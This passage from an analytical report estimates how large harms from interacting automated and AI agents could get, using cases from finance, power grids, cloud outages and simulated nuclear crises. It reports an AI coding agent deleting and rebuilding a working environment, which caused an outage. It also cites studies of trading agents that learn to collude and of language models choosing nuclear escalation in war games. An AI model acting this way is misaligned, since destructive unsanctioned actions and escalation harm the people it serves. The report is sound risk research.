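The causes are still disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund's program never sold directly into existing bids, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders did. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade body, lists illegal manipulation among the causes. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

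### Knight Capital and the crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost a large sum because its own systems failed to pass on how much of each customer's order had been filled. The firm had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held a disused program, and a setting in the new code switched it on. The program no longer counted filled shares, so it kept sending orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

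Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks, whose prices moved by more than 10%. Some other traders lost money as a result, and others gained.

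The crypto liquidations of 10–11 October 2025 more closely resemble the cascades described in the previous section. Crypto prices fell after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed heavily to bet on rising prices. When such a trader's collateral runs short, the exchange's software closes the position by selling, which lowers the price and exhausts the next trader's collateral. CoinGlass, a crypto data company, counted about $19 billion in forced closures, affecting some 1.6 million traders. On some exchanges, the funds set aside for losses on these positions ran out, and the software began closing other traders' profitable positions to cover the gap.

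That $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the amount traders lost. A trader who borrows to hold a $10 position with $1 of collateral loses about $1 when the exchange closes the position. If everyone had borrowed at that ratio, they would have lost about $1.9 billion in total. The average ratio isn't public, but if it was below 19 to 1, the total loss exceeded $1 billion.

### Three different losses

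Reports of a crash often mix up market value lost on paper, money that investors actually lost, and lost economic output. Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at $100, and one investor sells 1,000 of them at $90. The company's market value falls by $100 million on paper. The seller receives $10,000 less than they would have at $100, and if the price returns to $100, the buyer has gained that $10,000. The company still produces as much as before.

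| Event | Market value lost on paper | Money somebody lost | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 6 May 2010 | About $1 trillion at the lowest point, mostly regained the same day | Perhaps $200 million or more for small investors | No known estimate |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No total published | More than $460 million | No known estimate |
| Crypto, October 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Perhaps $1–4 billion in collateral, depending on borrowing | No known estimate |

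The trillion-dollar figure for 2010 comes from SIFMA, and the $200 million figure comes from *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC. She estimated that falling prices had triggered more than $2 billion of small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops below a set price. As a hypothetical illustration, she calculated that those investors would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price. This figure excludes other investors' losses and the gains on the other side. She later described the day as very profitable for high-frequency traders, according to *SEC Chairman*, a post by ICI, the US investment fund industry's trade body.

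OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to "economic damage" without saying which of these losses it means. If paper losses count, the 2010 crash caused about five times the $200 billion at the low end of OpenAI's threshold. But US shares are now worth more than $50 trillion, so an ordinary 1% fall erases over $500 billion on paper, and nobody would call that a catastrophe. The most sensible reading of economic damage seems to be lost output plus realised losses that ruin people or firms, and by that measure the 2010 crash falls far short of the threshold.

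SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage and losses fits realised losses better. A court would not normally excuse someone who had cost investors $1 billion just because other traders had gained as much. Small investors' known losses in 2010 were about a fifth of that threshold, Knight's were a little under half, and the October 2025 liquidations may have exceeded it.

### Why these markets recovered

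The five-second halt in 2010 worked because it stopped trading for everyone at once. Orders could still arrive, so buyers could gather before trading resumed. The firms' own automatic shutdowns had the opposite effect, because each one removed a possible buyer while sellers kept trading. Whether a safeguard calms a market can therefore depend on whether all participants stop together.

The market-wide trading halts that existed in 2010 did not take effect that day because, according to Schapiro, the Dow Jones index never fell by the 10% needed to trigger them. Regulators and exchanges quickly added halts for individual stocks that moved 10% within five minutes.

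Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. level. This protected many small investors. But during the crash, a firm that bought a falling share and sold it elsewhere risked a loss if an exchange later cancelled only one of the two trades. The CFTC and SEC staffs list this worry among the reasons firms hesitated to return to the market.

Much of the rest of the recovery came from people who had money and their own view of what companies were worth. They checked their data, found no disaster and bought. If AI agents replaced most of these people and relied on the same few models, a trading pause would give the agents time to check their data but would not give them different opinions.

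Central banks intervene when a crash threatens lenders. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6%, partly because programs meant to protect portfolios sold more shares as prices dropped. The US Federal Reserve promised to supply banks with cash, and no recession followed. In 2025 the crypto market had no central bank to support it and no trading halt across its exchanges. Binance, the largest exchange, paid affected users about $283 million in compensation, but bitcoin did not regain its early October price in the following weeks.

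### How a crash could become a crisis

Prices recover quickly when sellers chose to sell, but they may not when investors must sell to repay loans. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of shares, bought with $8 billion of borrowed money, and its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 15% of its assets. If prices fall by 10%, the fund has $9 billion of shares and $1 billion of its own money, which is only 11% of its assets. To get back to 15%, it must sell $2.33 billion of shares, leaving $6.67 billion. If these sales push prices down another 5%, the fund's own money falls to $0.67 billion and it must sell a further $1.9 billion.

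In this example, each round is smaller than the last. But if several funds hold the same shares, each fund's sales also trigger sales by the others, and R from the previous section can rise above 1. Lenders usually recalculate how much collateral they require once or a few times a day. In 2010, most prices had recovered before many lenders could have asked for more. A fall of the same size that lasted overnight would have been much more dangerous.

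Forced selling has caused large losses without AI agents. When the investment firm Archegos failed to meet its lenders' demands in March 2021, banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse. In September 2022 British pension funds had to sell government bonds to raise collateral, which lowered bond prices and led to more demands for collateral. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the cycle.

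The next step is a run, in which creditors withdraw money because they expect others to. This can be rational, because a sound but illiquid bank survives if everyone stays, but if everyone leaves, the last to leave may lose money. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to take $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and it failed the next day. That weekend, US authorities guaranteed all its deposits.

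After a run, banks that have lost money lend less, and firms that can't borrow cut jobs and investment. This is how the 2008 crisis reached people who owned no shares. US output fell by about 4% between late 2007 and mid-2009, or roughly $600 billion a year.

### What AI agents might add

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that AI could either steady or destabilise the financial system, depending on the goals firms give their AI systems, how severe the shock is and how the systems expect one another to act. They think AI's speed is likely to make future crises more intense than past ones. A bank's AI system choosing between lending on and withdrawing would reason as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did, but it might finish in minutes. Regulators had a weekend to respond in March 2023 and might not have one next time. This argument rests on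 economic theory, since no AI system has yet set off such a crisis.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then act alike under stress. It added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board (November 2024), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few suppliers and more closely correlated markets among the weaknesses AI could worsen.

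The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020. These funds are small, and frequent trading doesn't by itself show that they sold together. The IMF suggested that exchanges and regulators review their trading halts and collateral rules to account for faster trading.

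### Experiments with trading agents

In laboratory tests, language models often copy other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), of the US Federal Reserve, repeated a classic experiment on herding with language models as the traders. Each trader gets a private, imperfect clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, then chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and copying the others. The models relied mainly on their clues and chose rationally more often than the human participants had. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when herding was the profitable choice.

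In a second classic experiment, people trade an asset whose true value everyone can work out, yet they regularly bid its price far above that value until it crashes. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, ran the same market with language models, using either copies of one model or several competing models. The models priced the asset close to its true value and produced only mild bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

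These results are evidence against the simplest worry, that AI traders will panic and follow one another. They are less informative about correlated failure. Agents can all sell at once without copying anyone if they read the same news and reach the same conclusion, and the previous section showed that language models often make the same mistakes. Everyone in the Henning experiment could calculate the right price, whereas real crashes happen when nobody is sure of it and the market needs traders who disagree.

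Other simulated markets have behaved less reassuringly. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) gave language-model agents roles such as value investor, momentum trader (one who buys what has been rising) and market maker, and had them trade through a realistic order book. The agents kept to their strategies, and prices formed bubbles and reacted slowly to news, as in real markets. Lopez-Lira notes that agents with similar models and instructions might respond alike and destabilise a market.

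Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied simpler programs that learn by trial and error. Several programs with private information about an asset traded against each other and could not communicate. They learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their joint profits. In some markets they did this by punishing one another after suspicious price moves. In others, the cause was a shared flaw in learning, which made each program abandon an aggressive strategy too soon after bad luck with it. Both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. Lower liquidity isn't itself a crash, but the 2010 crash began in a market with few willing buyers.

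All these experiments involve modest numbers of traders and no lenders, so they cannot produce a margin call, a run or a failing bank. They provide evidence on whether AI agents could start a price fall, but whether the fall would turn into a crisis depends on how much investors have borrowed and who holds the debt.

### Which severity bar a crash could reach

A trading failure alone could reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Three firms that each made Knight's mistake on the same morning would lose about $1.4 billion, and Archegos cost its lenders ten times the threshold. If several firms ran trading agents on the same faulty model, a loss of that size would require no new kind of failure. Whether a firm's lost money counts as loss of property under the law is unsettled.

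It would take more than 400 losses the size of Knight's to reach OpenAI's bar of $200 billion, and trading halts and position limits would probably stop such a run of failures long before that. The plausible way for a crash to do that much damage is by disrupting lending enough to cause a recession. The US economy now produces about $30 trillion a year, so a recession far milder than 2008's, cutting output by two-thirds of 1% for a year, would cost $200 billion.

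Interacting agents could cause such a recession only if prices stayed down long enough for lenders to demand collateral, the resulting sales bankrupted or frightened banks, and central banks responded too late or too weakly. Markets crashed this way long before frontier AI, but agents could make a lasting fall in prices more likely by withdrawing from the market together. They could also speed up the whole sequence, which matters most for the central bankers who have to decide whether to lend.

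## Cascading failures in power grids, cloud services and networks

A share price can recover within minutes because nothing physical has broken, but operators have to restart a failed power grid or cloud service step by step. Hospitals, water pumps and payment systems may have to wait for service to return. Grids and cloud services also depend on many automatic devices that respond to one another, and investigators have reconstructed several grid and cloud failures in detail.

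### How a blackout spreads

Electricity flows along every available path between power stations and customers. When one line disconnects, its load immediately moves to the remaining lines. They heat up and sag, and if a line appears to have a problem, an automatic switch called a protective relay disconnects it too.

The classic case is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, described in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At about 2:14 p.m. the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled, and nobody in the control room realised it for more than an hour. At 3:05 a high-voltage line near Cleveland short-circuited on an overgrown tree while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines. One line, loaded to 88%, hit a tree at 3:32, and another, loaded to 93%, hit one at 3:41. Each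 loss put more strain on the lower-voltage lines, which then began to fail.

At 4:05:57 the Sammis-Star power line disconnected although nothing had touched it. Its relay detected short circuits by measuring current and voltage, and very heavy current combined with low voltage looked the same as a distant short circuit, so the relay disconnected the line as designed. The line's power shifted to other lines and pushed them past their own relay settings. Soon a huge surge was flowing around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, where more relays reacted to it as if it were a fault. Generators disconnected to protect themselves from the swings, and by 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

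The failure spread slowly for an hour, then crossed much of the north-east in seven minutes. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. This one stopped by itself, partly because denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed the swings, and partly because the failing region had by then separated from the rest of the grid.

About 50 million people lost power. Parts of the United States waited four days for it to return, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates of $4–10 billion for the cost in the United States alone. Most of the relays had protected their own lines as their settings required, but their combined actions caused the damage. Interaction risks between AI agents follow the same pattern, although the relays were only simple switches.

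The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a different mechanism, excessive voltage. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, steps that calmed earlier power swings had already raised the voltage as a side effect. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but affects voltage. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts (MW) near Granada disconnected. Another 727 MW went 19 seconds later, and 928 MW a second after that. Each loss removed some of that absorption and raised the voltage further, which made more generators disconnect. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the whole peninsula was dark by 12:33:29, about half a minute after the Granada loss.

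The automatic defences disconnected customers, which is the right response when there is too little generation but does not cure excess voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, which could have lowered the voltage, but staff switched them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years. The chair of its board said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

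Operators rebuilt the grid from power stations that can start without outside electricity, a procedure called a black start. Some first attempts failed, but Portugal's transmission system was back by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest. The Spanish employers' association CEOE estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, and the bank RBC at €2.25–4.5 billion.

### When an outage becomes a mass-casualty event

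Even a short blackout kills people, though few of the deaths are obvious at the time. Anderson and Bell found in *Lights out* (2012) that during New York City's 2003 blackout, accidental deaths more than doubled and deaths from disease rose by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in total. Emergency calls for breathing and heart problems also rose, and Prezant, Clair and colleagues, in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, attributed the increase to respiratory devices that stopped working. The city's health department estimates in *How power outages affect health* that 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

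The 2025 Iberian blackout had eight reported deaths. A preprint, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared the number of deaths that week with the number expected and found about 167 more in Spain over the two days after the blackout, mostly among very old women. The estimate ranges from 28 to 300, and the study found no clear excess in Portugal.

The Texas outage of February 2021 was much worse because it lasted for days in freezing weather. Ice and cold shut down power plants, gas wells and pipelines. Early on 15 February the grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering utilities to cut power to customers, eventually by as much as 20,000 MW, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Some of those cuts hit gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants that could still run. A University of Houston survey found that more than two-thirds of Texans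 lost power at some point, for 42 hours on average.

Most Texan homes use electric heating. Pipes froze and burst, water plants lost power, and more than 12 million people had to boil their water or had none. The state health department counted 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from hypothermia. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning after burning fuel indoors, or because they couldn't get dialysis or oxygen. An analysis of excess deaths by BuzzFeed News put the toll at about 700. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported estimates of $80–130 billion in economic losses, which include damage from the storm itself.

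These figures allow a rough estimate of how large an outage would have to be to kill 2,000 people, the low end of OpenAI's "thousands". If about 20 million Texans lost power and 700 died, the rate was 35 deaths per million people affected. At that rate, an outage in the same conditions would have to affect about 57 million people, roughly twice the population of Texas. A longer outage would kill as many while affecting fewer people, because food, medicine and fuel for backup generators would run out.

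A much longer outage followed Hurricane Maria, which destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. The last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first five and a half months, among 3.3 million people. Some of the deaths happened in the storm itself, and no one has cleanly separated those caused by the outage from the rest, but interrupted medical care was a major cause. The estimate meets OpenAI's threshold, but the hurricane physically wrecked the lines, which a software malfunction would not normally do.

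### Automated systems that failed together

None of the blackouts above began with software agents interacting badly. Three recent incidents come closer, and none of them needed an attacker.

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. The line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it several times, as they should, because most faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip, making six in 82 seconds. Many data centres had controls that switched to backup power after three dips within a minute. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Data Center Dynamics'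 *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the total loss at about 1,500 MW, from 60 data centres. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the two sets of controls.

Nobody lost power, and operators soon brought the voltage back to normal. But grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, not for so many customers disconnecting at once, which leaves too much electricity on the grid. It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took out one Virginia line and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. That raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect.

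This was a small cascade, in which the second wave was 37% of the size of the first. That gives an R, as used earlier for cascades, of about 0.4, so it died out quickly. PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes. Six days earlier, the US energy regulator FERC had ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres and similar loads. The first rules are due by the end of 2026 but won't yet require data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips. By late 2024 Dominion, the local utility, had contracts for data centres that could use 40,000 MW, more than ten times the load that disconnected in July 2026.

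The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on 19–20 October 2025 began with two copies of the same program getting in each other's way. The programs, which AWS calls DNS Enactors, maintain the DNS records that tell computers where to find a service, in this case the database DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* sets out the sequence, in which the two copies can be called A and B:

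1. A checked that its plan for the records was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. B picked up a much newer plan and applied it everywhere.
3. A, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the main record with its old plan.
4. B's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was many versions out of date. The main record was now empty, and neither copy could repair it.

AWS runs several Enactors independently so that one can take over if another fails. Each ran as programmed, and testing any one alone would probably have found no fault.

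Engineers restored the record by hand in under three hours, but the disruption lasted over fourteen. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of them while the database was down. When the database returned, the system tried to re-register all the servers at once and fell so far behind that its requests expired before it could finish them. Later, an automatic health check removed working equipment from service because new servers had not yet received their network settings. Engineers had to slow down the server management system and switch off the health check's automatic removals. AWS then disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Parametrix, a company that insures and models cloud outages, estimated direct losses to US companies at $500–650 million.

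On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed couldn't download the fix, so people had to repair most of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The failure didn't spread from machine to machine. It is a real example of the shared-cause case described earlier, with one supplier in place of the common model. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but the loss was about ten times that of the AWS outage because the affected computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

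### How large these failures get

The table compares each case with SB 53's threshold (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or losses above $1 billion) and with the low end of OpenAI's threshold (2,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses).

| Event | Time to restore service | Deaths | Estimated cost | Highest bar reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Up to 4 days | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion (US only) | SB 53 |
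| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Up to 11 months | 2,975, including storm deaths | About $90 billion, mostly storm damage | OpenAI, on deaths |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to 4 days | 246 counted, perhaps 700 | $80–130 billion, including storm damage | SB 53 |
| Virginia, 2024 and 2026 | No customers lost supply | None reported | None published | Neither |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours to days | No reliable count | $5.4 billion | SB 53, on cost |
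| Iberia, 2025 | Up to 16 hours | 8 reported, perhaps 167 | €1.6–4.5 billion | SB 53 |
| AWS, 2025 | Over 14 hours | No reliable count | $500–650 million | Neither |

Interacting AI agents caused none of these events. The table is also biased towards failures large enough for someone to investigate. Statistics on ordinary blackouts are a better guide to how often a very large one might happen.

Carreras, Dobson and colleagues analysed 15 years of records of North American blackouts and found that blackout sizes have a heavy tail, like the cascades near R = 1 described earlier. The frequency of blackouts of a given size was roughly proportional to that size raised to a power between −1.3 and −2. With an exponent of −2, a blackout of at least 10,000 MW is a tenth as likely as one of at least 1,000 MW, and with −1.3 it is half as likely. Because a blackout ten times larger does at least ten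 times the damage, the rare large blackouts account for at least as much of the total expected harm as the common small ones.

The researchers' explanation is that a grid drifts towards its limits. Demand grows and companies use the lines harder until a blackout leads them to invest, and then the process starts again. The statistics don't prove this theory. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) retested 211 American blackouts and found that a power law fitted the largest ones well, but that the data couldn't rule out other curves with thinner tails. No grid can lose more power than it supplies, so the tail must end somewhere. Dobson also used utility records to estimate how line failures spread, and found that each failure tends to cause more further failures in the later rounds of a cascade. This fits the slow start and sudden end of the 2003 blackout.

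Losses above OpenAI's threshold appear mainly in hypothetical scenarios. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people. It estimates the loss at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the harshest version, in which the malware damages 100 generators. The first figure is about $2,600 for each person who loses power, compared with perhaps $100–250 for each American who lost power in the 2003 blackout. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the malware physically destroys equipment, which leaves some areas without power for weeks. The estimate also counts lost output over five years.

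In 2023 Lloyd's and Cambridge modelled an attack on a major payments system. Their central estimate was $3.5 trillion in lost world output over five years, about 0.7% of the total for that period. The estimates ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, depending on the assumed severity. The scenario requires a capable attacker. It shows how much a long failure could cost, but is not evidence that agents would cause one by accident.

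### What AI agents add

AI agents have little direct authority over power grids so far. California's grid operator agreed in 2025 to test Genie, a generative AI tool that reads and analyses reports of planned outages. PJM, another US grid operator, is working with Google to speed up studies of requests to connect new power plants. France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions in which AI agents control a simulated network, but people and conventional software still run the real grid.

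Automation is further along in energy bidding. Programs such as Tesla's Autobidder decide when large batteries charge and when they sell power, and submit bids without a person approving each one. They combine forecasts with optimisation and mostly don't use language models. In Australia, where the market sets a new price every five minutes, these programs control a large share of battery capacity.

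Bidding agents could plausibly disrupt a power grid by all acting at once. The grid of continental Europe keeps reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, which is the output of 600,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each. If agents based on one model ran that many batteries and all stopped selling in response to the same false price signal, they would use up the whole reserve in seconds. This alone would not cause a blackout, since the grid can still disconnect some customers, but it could if another fault happened at the same moment. The Iberian investigators raised a similar concern about fast changes in output, which in some places changed the voltage about as much as switching a large piece of equipment. Limits on how quickly a plant may change its output, which some Spanish generators did not have, would reduce this risk whether or not an AI agent was in charge.

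Agents can already make changes to cloud systems. Amazon's DevOps Agent investigates outages and suggests fixes, and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can apply fixes without approval if customers allow it. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS cost-tracking service had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025, after Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt its working environment. Amazon blamed access rights that a person had set incorrectly, and said the outage affected one service in one part of China. Only one agent was involved, so this was not an interaction failure. But many companies will soon have several agents responding to the same outage, perhaps each with partly outdated information about what the others have done. The AWS Enactors failed this way, and language-model agents are harder to predict.

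Agents might also prevent failures. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate measurements in 2003, and only its alarms had stopped. An agent reading those measurements would probably have noticed the lost lines and given operators up to an hour to reduce demand in Ohio. Agents might therefore make grid failures rarer overall, even if the remaining ones became more alike, which makes the net new criterion even harder for such failures to meet.

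The present limits on damage are mostly physical. A disturbance weakens with distance, and regions can disconnect from each other, as the rest of Europe did from Spain. Quebec and Texas run their own grids and connect to their neighbours mainly through links that don't transmit swings in frequency. Relays usually disconnect equipment before it is permanently damaged, so most plants can restart within hours or days. Manual control is less dependable than people tend to assume. It came too late in Spain, although it was the only thing that worked at AWS.

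Restarting a grid after a total collapse is the least tested of these protections. During the 2021 winter storm, Texas came within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of the point at which many more generators would have disconnected automatically. ERCOT's chief executive said a total collapse could have left the state without power for weeks or months. The Wall Street Journal later reported that nine of the 13 main power plants ERCOT counted on to restart the grid had had trouble during the storm. An outage lasting weeks in that weather could exceed OpenAI's thresholds for both deaths and costs. Agents could make such an outage more likely if operators came to depend on them for the restart, since both the agents and the data centres that run them need electricity and working networks.

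## Escalation between states that rely on AI advice

A nuclear war would kill far more people than a blackout, far faster, and nobody could undo it the way engineers can rebuild a grid. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Even the lower figure is 35 times the 2,000 deaths at the low end of OpenAI's threshold. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers think less smoke would rise high enough to do this, but the explosions alone would exceed every severity threshold described so far.

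The role of AI is much less certain. Nuclear-armed states had dangerous crises long before software could advise them, and no public evidence shows that a language model's advice has made one worse. Most of what researchers know about AI's effect comes from simulated crises, and how well those findings apply to real crises depends on how realistic the simulations are.

### How advice on both sides can feed a crisis

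Escalation is a sequence of moves that leads rivals in a crisis to more violent action than either planned. Suppose two states dispute a strait, and each has an AI system that reads satellite images and recommends responses to the other's moves. State A fears a surprise attack, so it spreads its aircraft over more airfields and switches on its air-defence radars. A state about to attack would do the same, to protect itself from retaliation. State B's system therefore reports a higher risk of attack and recommends putting missile forces on alert. State A's system detects the alert and recommends a stronger precaution. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which a step that makes one state safer makes its rival feel less safe.

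Escalation doesn't require either system to malfunction, but small errors can make it worse. Suppose each state wants only to match the other's last move, but its system overestimates the force of that move by 10%. Each reply is then 1.1 times as forceful as the last. After 24 replies, 12 from each side, the force has grown almost tenfold (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). This takes 12 days if each side replies once a day, or 12 hours if each replies once an hour.

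If State B's system instead underestimates by 10%, the two errors nearly cancel (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and the tension slowly subsides. Errors are less likely to cancel when states rely on similar models, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

The calculation leaves out the leaders, who can choose a weaker reply or call the other side. But they need time to do either. When American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike. After several days of argument, most favoured a naval blockade.

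Militaries want AI advice partly because it is fast. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, traces this to the fighter pilot John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. US doctrine now includes the idea that the side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately tends to win. Each state therefore has a reason to speed up, but if both do, both will have less time to notice a mistake.

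### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security think tank, calls the extreme case a "flash war". His book *Army of None* (2018) compares it to flash crashes in financial markets. Drones, missile defences or cyber tools on two sides could react to one another as trading programs do, turning a small incident into a battle before any commander understood how it began.

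The analogy fails when the fighting has to be stopped. An exchange interrupted the 2010 crash by halting trading for everyone at once, but states have no common authority that can halt a war this way. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it could not act within minutes, and any of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto the demand. A state that pauses alone may lose the forces it holds back, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pause first. Missile strikes also cannot be reversed afterwards, whereas the exchanges were able to cancel trades.

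In other respects the analogy with trading programs makes war look too easy to start. Those programs could buy and sell without asking anyone, and their owners often cared little where prices ended up. Ships take days to arrive, most weapons need a person's order, and leaders usually want very much to avoid war with a nuclear power. The analogy fits weapons that react automatically better than advice, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

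But that person may have only minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast would take much less. After the military detected the launch and briefed the president, perhaps ten minutes would remain.

If AI software checked the warning data in one minute instead of five, the president would have four more minutes to think. This benefit depends on leaders using the time to deliberate, and it shrinks if a rival uses its own faster analysis to strike sooner.

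### Nuclear use in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) was the first detailed test of language models in this role. In each game, eight agents running on the same model each controlled a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers ran 150 games, ten for each combination of five models and three starting points (no crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack).

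The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. No model's average score fell significantly over the 14 days from any starting point. In games that began without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. All the models tended to build up their forces, although they could have disarmed. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps.

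In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from an escalation ladder of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

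The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has no opponent. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models recommended what a real state should do. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The think tank CSIS ran the project with Scale AI, which sells AI planning tools to the US military.

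| Test | What the researchers counted | Share with nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 | Actions | 0% |
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | Actions | 0.1–0.2% |
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base (a model without safety training) | Actions | About 7% |
| Payne, three models | Games with at least one tactical nuclear strike | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues, eight models | Answers to escalation questions | Under 2% for every model |

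The figures seem to conflict mainly because their units differ. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. At 0.5%, 14% of games would. A small rate per decision can therefore add up to a large risk over a crisis. In Rivera and colleagues' games without an initial crisis, only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks, but that came to 1.2 attacks per game.

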